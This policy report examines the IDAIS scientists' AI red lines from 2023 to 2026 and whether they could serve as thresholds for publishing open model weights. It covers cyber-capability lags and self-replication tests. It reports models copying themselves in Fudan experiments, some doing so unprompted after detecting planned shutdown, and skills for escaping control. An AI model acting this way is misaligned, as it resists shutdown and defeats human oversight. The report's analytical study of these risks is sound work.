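# Chinese and Western scientists' red lines for AI, and whether they could become shared thresholds for releasing model weights

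## Open weights, red lines and unofficial diplomacy

Since October 2023, senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign joint statements about them. Their best-known statement, from Beijing in March 2024, lists "red lines", things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists signed as individuals, and the statement did not bind any government. But in 2026 the Chinese and American governments both began to restrict their countries' strongest models, and the list might help them decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

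### What it means to publish a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek consists mostly of numbers called weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly on examples until the model performs well. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of computer files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves, without paying for the original training again.

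Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights private and sell access. Customers send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only its answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, close accounts, fix a weakness for all users at once, and withdraw the model.

A developer who posts the weights for download gives up all of that. The model then runs on other people's machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan,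 Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Some protections can remain in place after a model's weights are published. The most promising is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that anyone trying to recover dangerous knowledge from the model finds less of it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. They also list the real-world effectiveness of all such techniques as a gap in the evidence.

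Open weights also have large benefits, which any rule on publication has to take into account. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to outsiders. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings. Communities too small to interest a large company can adapt it to their language. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, opens with a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Open models can also be much cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared models on a long simulated cyberattack. Based on advertised prices, it put the cost of one run at about $85 for two closed models from the American company Anthropic and $1.19 for an open one from DeepSeek.

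"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". In software, open source means that others can inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole product. Most AI developers who call a model open publish the weights but keep the training data private. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data makes little difference to how dangerous a release is, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

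A rule about publication covers only the releases a developer chooses to make. Weights can also be stolen, and stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

### Who publishes weights, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies led in open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The main ones are Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). The American companies Nvidia and Reflection also released open-weight models during the year, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

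A company's nationality does not determine how it releases its models. The research organisation Epoch AI lists several of Alibaba's stronger Qwen models as available only through paid access. It lists Google's Gemma 4 as open-weight with restrictions on its use, although Google's main Gemini models are closed.

Open models trail the best closed ones, and researchers usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. These estimates are uncertain, because Epoch's uncertainty range for each model is about ten points, which is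 more than the average gap.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest count, using a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day while no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Both comparisons use only closed models that the public could buy, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

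Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also about three. These averages give little support to the frequent press reports that the gap is closing.

An average over many tests can hide the abilities that matter most for safety. AISI measured one of these, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, in two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and published the results in July 2026. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically trained beginner to problems for an expert, and simulated company networks that the model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the main simulated network, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it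 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI did not try hard to bring out each open model's full ability. AISI also warns against applying the result to anything except cyber.

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in the same month and, at least on this point, agreed with the other government's testers. It found the model's cyber skill comparable to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and its overall ability comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

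A newer estimate puts open models further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber work and places it 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. The gap is probably larger because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen in April 2026. AISI had cautioned that it could not tell from its own figures whether open models would make similar jumps. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a lag of 6 to 7 months puts it level with closed models from January or February, before the jumps in April.

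The lag makes decisions about weights urgent. Within about half a year, anyone may be able to download a model that can do what only a few closed models can do today, without the safeguards, unless the developers or their governments decide otherwise. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to prepare. The lag also means that a common rule would affect the two countries unequally. As long as the strongest open models are Chinese, a capability limit on releasing weights would affect Chinese companies first, about three months before American ones by Raschka's count.

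### Red lines and thresholds

A red line is something that no AI system should do or enable, whatever the benefit. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a stated duty begins, such as a duty to test further or strengthen security. In this report, a release threshold is a capability threshold at which the duty is to keep the model's weights private.

OpenAI applied thresholds of this kind to its own open models in August 2025. Before it published the weights of the two gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to do harmful tasks, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It reported that these versions stayed below its "high" capability thresholds, and it published the weights.

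GLM-5.3 illustrates the difference between a red line and a capability threshold. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A model that has this skill but has attacked nobody would not cross a red line that forbids AI systems to carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own. Yet Z.ai acted because of the skill measured in tests, much as a capability threshold would have required.

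Z.ai's next step also shows why the rule has to include the consequence. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to examine the model, then released the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic had placed a lasting restriction on their most capable cyber models, which only registered organisations could use. At the end of October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai's delay gave defenders two weeks, whereas a release threshold at or below GLM-5.3's level would have kept the weights private.

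A differently worded red line might also have applied to the model. If the line forbade AI systems from *enabling* serious attacks by people, cheap, working attack code would come close to crossing it. Such a line would need to define how serious an attack must be and how much help counts, and the scientists' list leaves much of this undefined.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between governments, and they are the only kind in which a state can commit itself to anything. American and Chinese officials held track one talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024.

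Track two diplomacy consists of talks between private individuals from different countries, usually scholars, scientists or retired officials, none of whom acts for a government. IDAIS is an example. Participants can explore ideas without their governments having to defend them, and they can keep meeting when official relations are bad, but they can't promise what their governments will do. Their independence from government is a matter of degree, since many work at state-funded institutes or once held office.

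Track 1.5 diplomacy brings together officials and private experts, as at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference attended by defence officials and academics. The *International AI Safety Report* has a somewhat similar mix, though it is a written assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and independent scientists had full control over the text. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, whereas the IDAIS scientists said what AI systems should never do.

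When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025, there was no shared standard for releasing model weights. One company could release a model after hardly any testing, even if another thought a similar model too dangerous to publish. The problem is harder between states because downloads cross borders. If either Washington or Beijing makes its companies withhold a model while the other allows the release of an equal one, people in both countries can get the dangerous capability, and the more cautious country has also given up the market. This is the case for a common threshold, but it also gives each government reason to distrust one it can't check. It is unclear whether a list signed by private scientists could become a rule that leads two rival states to withhold weights.

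## What the five joint statements say, 2023 to 2026

The red lines come from the second of five IDAIS meetings. The scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026, and signed a statement each time. The Beijing statement contains nothing about open models. The scientists addressed open models in the Oxford and London statements, but didn't ask developers in either one to keep weights private permanently.

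Four scientists convened the first meeting and have signed all five statements: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

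### Who organises, pays for and signs the statements

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised the Oxford meeting, as its staff describe in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every meeting since, each time with at least one partner. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a project legally and financially housed within FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024.

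The known funding comes from American philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to the Forum, totaling $1,167,513, for its work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. These records don't cover what the Chinese partners contributed to the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. IDAIS states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

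People who work for AI companies do sign, however. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Beijing statement, and the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice one. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI, Google or Meta appears on IDAIS's lists of signatories for the first four meetings.

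On the same lists, people working in China made up 4 of the 19 signatories in Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, just over a third in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. These counts include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed all of these statements except Oxford's.

The signatories don't speak for their employers. IDAIS prints their posts beside their names, but the statements only make recommendations to governments and developers and don't commit the signatories' institutions to anything. Zhang Peng's signature in 2024, for instance, did not commit Zhipu to withhold any model. Some signatories work close to government. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an executive at Singapore's state media and technology regulator. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute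 that advises on policy and helps write technical standards. Their signatures suggest that people who advise governments found the wording acceptable, but they don't represent official positions.

### Oxford, October 2023: registration, including open-source copies

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Besides Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the signatories from Chinese institutions were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The larger Western group included Max Tegmark of MIT, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto.

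*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) contains the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They believed these dangers together might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades".

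Their first recommendation was that governments should require anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold to register it, "including open-source copies and derivatives". A derivative is a version that someone has altered, for example by training it further. A company that published a model above the threshold would have to register it, and so would anyone who downloaded and retrained it.

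The Oxford statement mentions open models only in its call for registration, which would not stop anyone from publishing weights. The signatories wanted registration so that governments could see emerging risks they were missing, but they didn't say how capable a model must be before it has to be registered. A rule to register every copy would also be hard to enforce once people had downloaded the weights.

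Another recommendation has larger consequences for open weights, although the signatories did not spell them out. They asked for "clear red lines" and for rapid shutdown of any system that crosses one, including all its copies. They also asked governments to cooperate to make such a shutdown possible. But nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public, so governments that took the demand literally would have to prevent the publication of any model that might later cross a line.

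The signatories also wanted developers to prove in advance that their most advanced systems would not cross the lines, during training and before deployment. The English version requires them to do this "to regulators' satisfaction". The Chinese version is firmer because developers must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence. Russell was blunter in the announcement, saying that if developers could not demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

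Most of the remaining recommendations would give governments more information. Governments should monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers' information security and model safety. Developers should hand over their risk assessments and predict how their systems will behave in outside tests and after deployment. The signatories asked developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

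The Oxford signatories did not list any red lines. They left that to the next meeting.

### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who won a Nobel Prize later that year, joined the series at this meeting. The other Western signatories included Bengio, Russell, Hadfield and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Fu Ying, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, and Huang Tiejun, who had become chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

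The signatories compared their task to the scientific and diplomatic work that helped to avert nuclear war. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list and planned to extend at later meetings:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must be unable to reproduce or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
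- Power seeking: no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
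- Deception: no AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The red lines are worded differently, which matters for decisions about release. The replication, cyberattack and deception lines forbid abilities. A model would cross the cyberattack line as soon as it could carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own, even if it never had. The power-seeking line forbids actions, so a model crosses it only when it takes them. The weapons line is mainly about uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available.

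A ban on an ability is much closer to a capability threshold than a ban on an action, because testers can look for an ability before anyone publishes the model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can turn published browser fixes into working attacks, could therefore cross the Beijing line even if nobody had misused it. That would depend on whether the model could complete a whole attack without human help and on how much damage counts as serious. The signatories did not define "serious", "substantially" or "unduly". Researchers who have since tried to test whether models have crossed some of the lines have had to supply their own definitions.

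The deception line protects the other four. If a model can hide what it is able to do, a reassuring test result means little.

To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that governments immediately register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. A threshold could be based on capability, as in the Oxford statement, or on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it knows what the model can do. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

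Those levers are the closest the Beijing signatories came to addressing open weights. Publishing weights is a way of distributing a model, so a government with such a lever could presumably stop it. But the statement doesn't mention open source, open weights or release, or specify which models are dangerous enough for a government to act. The government would also have to act before the weights were published.

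The signatories also said that national regulators should adopt consistent requirements and that an international audit should check each country's rules. A country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets for its AI. The signatories wanted multilateral institutions with the power to enforce the red lines and ensure that countries share the benefits of AI broadly. This scheme is far more demanding than registration because many states would have to agree on the standards, the auditor and the penalty.

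The signatories wanted researchers to turn the red lines into usable tests before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them. They recommended investing in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and in automated evaluation with human oversight. Developers would have to use rigorous experiments, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. As in Oxford, the signatories asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

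### Venice, September 2024: thresholds before the red lines

At the third meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, participants worked on how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed again. New Western signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

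IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to cooperate on AI safety and to keep that cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. It made three proposals.

Under the proposal on emergency preparedness, each state would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a response). The authorities would also report incidents and prepare a global plan for severe ones. Over time, the body could set standards for checking that states enforce their rules, and countries that failed to comply might lose market access.

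The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, adds an early-warning threshold to the red lines. The signatories defined it as a level of capability indicating that a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, which engineers also prepare for other dangerous technologies. The Venice signatories wanted a quantitative one strong enough to convince the scientific community. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

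The reason for asking for more than tests is that tests give only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". A tester who fails to get a model to do something dangerous may have missed the right method.

This framework resembles a release threshold more closely than anything in the Beijing statement. It includes a duty that begins at a measured capability and an outside check on the developer. But the Venice statement contains nothing about open source, open weights or release, and the signatories did not say whether deployment includes publishing the weights. The duties that follow deployment also fit closed models much better. Developers were to monitor their systems continuously and build in checks that would shut a model down safely if someone ran it outside its intended setting. Neither measure works on copies that other people run and can alter.

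The third proposal was for independent research on AI safety and verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists. Verification means checking another party's claims without relying on its word. The researchers would first look for ways for a state to check a developer's test results without exposing the developer's secrets. Later, states might use similar methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software records of what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They hoped that states able to check compliance would accept limits on AI, as rival states had in earlier international agreements.

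### Shanghai, July 2025: deception and verifiable lines

The fourth meeting was held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference there. The Safe AI Forum's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Western signatories of the statement included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Hadfield, Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese signatories included Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, the two CAICT experts and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun.

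The main subject was now deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the main change, since the earlier statements had described such risks as largely in the future. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has a stake in the statement because its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed it.

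The signatories made three demands, according to IDAIS's summary. Developers should have to rigorously evaluate their advanced models, red-team them, and monitor them before and after deployment. The international community should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections afterwards.

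Under the second demand, red lines must now be verifiable, so that others can check whether a system has crossed one. Concordia AI also describes them as "behavioral", which fits IDAIS's reference to actions, whereas most of the Beijing lines forbid abilities. Watching behaviour makes sense when the worry is that a system will deceive the people in charge of it. It is a poorer guide to publishing weights, because a model that behaves well for its developer may behave differently after someone else retrains it.

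Neither IDAIS's summary nor Concordia AI's account of the statement mentions open weights, registration or limits on release. The demand for monitoring after deployment has the same drawback for open models as the one in the Venice statement.

The Oxford signatories asked for "sufficient human control" in 2023, before the Shanghai statement. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* therefore overstates the Shanghai statement's novelty by describing it as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control.

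### London, April 2026: attacks by non-state actors

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders of the series among the signatories. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news page from the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, includes the English original of the declaration and the official Chinese translation.

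This time the signatories wrote about non-state actors who use AI to attack others. They used the term for individuals, criminal groups and other bodies outside government. They wrote that AI enables more people to cause harm and increases the harm they can cause. Attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or electrical grids had once required well-resourced teams.

The signatories also forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year" (by April 2027). They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage. As evidence, they cited leading systems' ability to complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and to find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

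The forecast is plausible, but it will be hard to check because the signatories did not list the state-level capabilities they had in mind. Nor did they explain how they arrived at one year. An attacker also needs access to a capable model that will help, and open models are one way to get it. If the strongest closed models of April 2026 already had these capabilities, and open models lag by about half a year, anyone with suitable hardware would have access to them within the year.

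The most important recommendation for open weights is that governments and developers should together set thresholds of cyber capability, and that a model that reaches one should undergo testing before deployment and a "delayed release". The signatories recommend putting this into a "legal compact" rather than relying on voluntary promises alone. The delay would leave time to assess the risk and repair weaknesses, and the signatories considered it particularly important for open-weight releases, "which are irreversible".

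The delay requested by the London signatories is the measure in the statements closest to a release threshold, but it is not one. They said the delay need not be permanent, but not how long it should last or what would end it. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 could count under this wording, although the company made that decision itself and the signatories wanted thresholds with legal force. They also did not say whether they meant one compact for many countries or a separate one in each.

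Two other recommendations would be stricter if governments applied them to open models. The signatories wanted developers of models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities to control access, for example by checking users' identities. They also wanted "high-consequence" biological capabilities limited to approved users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until society had better defences. No developer can check the identity of everyone who runs a downloadable model, so both recommendations, taken literally, would rule out publishing the weights of a model with those capabilities, although the signatories did not draw that conclusion.

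For open-weight models, the signatories recommended filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data. They called this one of the few protections available for such models and said it might slow the spread of dangerous abilities. They did not consider it a lasting solution on its own, and asked researchers to find out how well it works on full-sized models. They also asked governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen data, because someone could use it to train the knowledge back into a filtered model.

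The biological section rests on more evidence than the Oxford scientists had in 2023. The signatories reported that within two years, leading systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Controlled studies had found that AI helped people write virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did. By mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is well short of helping them make a weapon.

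They asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers. For biology, they suggested levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with early access for the authorities so that developers would not make the most consequential judgements alone. Outside the AI companies, they recommended protecting critical infrastructure, sharing threat information across borders, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

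The English and Chinese versions make the same recommendations, with small differences. For example, near the end, the English version refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The two versions agree in substance on open weights, and the Chinese version describes open-weight models as impossible to recall once released.

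### What stayed constant and what moved

The treatment of open models did not develop steadily from one meeting to the next.

| Statement | Open source or open weights | Registration | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Registration should include "open-source copies and derivatives" | Mandatory above a capability threshold | No mention |
| Beijing, 2024 | No mention | For models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds | No mention, but governments should have levers over "distribution" |
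| Venice, 2024 | No mention | Among the minimum measures for states | No mention, but a safety case before deployment |
| Shanghai, 2025, as summarised by IDAIS and Concordia AI | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| London, 2026 | Open-weight releases are "irreversible"; developers should filter hazardous biological data | No mention | Cyber thresholds should trigger testing and delay |

The London statement also contains the phrase "open-source", but only in a request that developers publish their filtering tools. The statement omits registration, which the signatories wanted in each of the first three statements, and the phrase "red lines". These omissions do not show that the scientists had abandoned either idea, because each meeting had its own subject, and red lines for AI systems that act on their own are less useful against a criminal who uses a model as a tool.

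The signatories came to expect danger sooner. In Oxford they wrote of the coming decades, in Beijing of "our lifetimes", and in Shanghai of behaviour that some systems already showed. In London they forecast danger within a year. But the London forecast is about cyberattacks by people, with loss of control among the "broader set of risks ahead", whereas the early statements dealt with misuse and the possible loss of human control.

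The proposals for international institutions became more modest in London. The Beijing and Venice signatories had wanted international bodies and the threat of lost market access, and the Venice signatories had also asked states to recognise one another's safety frameworks. The London signatories recommended testing capacity within each leading country and cooperation on cross-border threats. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Oxford signatories had referred only to "leading AI nations". The London statement does not include the request for a third of research spending, which had become "a significant fraction" in Venice.

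The signatories in Oxford, Beijing and Venice said developers should have to show that an advanced system is safe before deploying it. The Shanghai and London signatories still demanded testing before deployment. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements mention thresholds, but none gives a number or names a test that a developer could use to determine when its model had reached one.

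## What the replication and weapons lines forbid, and what tests show

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), claimed that AI had already crossed one of the meeting's red lines. That claim is right on only one reading of the line, because the Beijing signatories did not make clear whether they were forbidding self-replication itself or the ability to do it. The weapons line is even vaguer, and the largest experiment on it so far could not establish whether a model had crossed it.

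### Copying as an act and as an ability

Under the replication line, an AI system must not be "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The words "able to" suggest that the line forbids an ability, but people approve acts, such as the making of a particular copy. A model that can copy itself with permission still has that ability without permission.

If the line forbids an act, a system crosses it only by copying itself without approval. The literal wording favours a ban on the ability, but later versions don't always keep that wording. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cited the Beijing statement, listed the act of "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do.

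The signatories also said that a system should need both human approval and human assistance to copy itself. Taken literally, this means that a system crosses the line if it copies itself without help, even on an engineer's orders. The signatories may have meant only that people should stay in control of copying. The difference matters for testing because testers usually tell the system to copy itself and then don't help it.

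What a system can do also depends on where it runs. A closed model can't make an independent copy of itself unless it first obtains its own weights, which the developer guards. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle. If the line forbids an ability, a model can therefore cross it just because its weights were published.

### Models told to copy themselves

The Fudan researchers chose open-weight models for a related reason. A copy of a closed system would still depend on the company's servers and stop working when the company switched them off. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, connecting each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer. They told it to replicate itself on that computer and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a second system with the same functions was running independently of the first at the end. Llama succeeded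 in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither model refused. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model server while trying to fix a fault.

A larger study followed in March 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 open-weight models ten trials each. This time a model had to copy itself to a separate virtual machine. The researchers supplied the login details but left out some of the necessary software, so that the model had to notice what was missing and install it. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best two, one from Mistral and one from Alibaba, succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. A Qwen model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 3. Models with higher scores on general tests tended to copy themselves more reliably.

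These models crossed the line, at least in a laboratory, if it forbids the ability to self-replicate, but not if it forbids only copying without approval, because the researchers had ordered every copy in these trials. Pan and colleagues also report a few experiments that come closer to unapproved copying, in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

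The results seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google, which had tested stronger closed models and rated the risk of replication as low. The Fudan researchers think the companies did not bring out their models' full ability. The Fudan program required a model to plan three steps ahead and divide its reasoning into more parts, and the researchers published the design so that others could check it. The tasks also differed. The companies had tested separate skills, such as installing a small open model on a rented computer, whereas the Fudan models had to copy themselves from start to finish on equipment prepared for the purpose. Either difference could explain part of the gap in results, and nobody ran both sets of models through both sets of tests.

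### From a prepared machine to the open internet

Copying onto a prepared machine is much easier than surviving outside a test. The Fudan researchers provided a computer with suitable hardware and a way into it. A system acting on its own would have to find or pay for a computer, move its files there undetected, and keep running after someone discovered it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) separately measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The institute's RepliBench has 20 tests of these skills, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on those tests.

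A real system would need to do all of these things in sequence. If it had a 60% chance of getting through each of four independent stages, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). The true figure for 2025 models was probably lower, because they were best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep their access to it. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But a low success rate is reassuring only if the system can't keep trying. At 13% per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 75% of the time.

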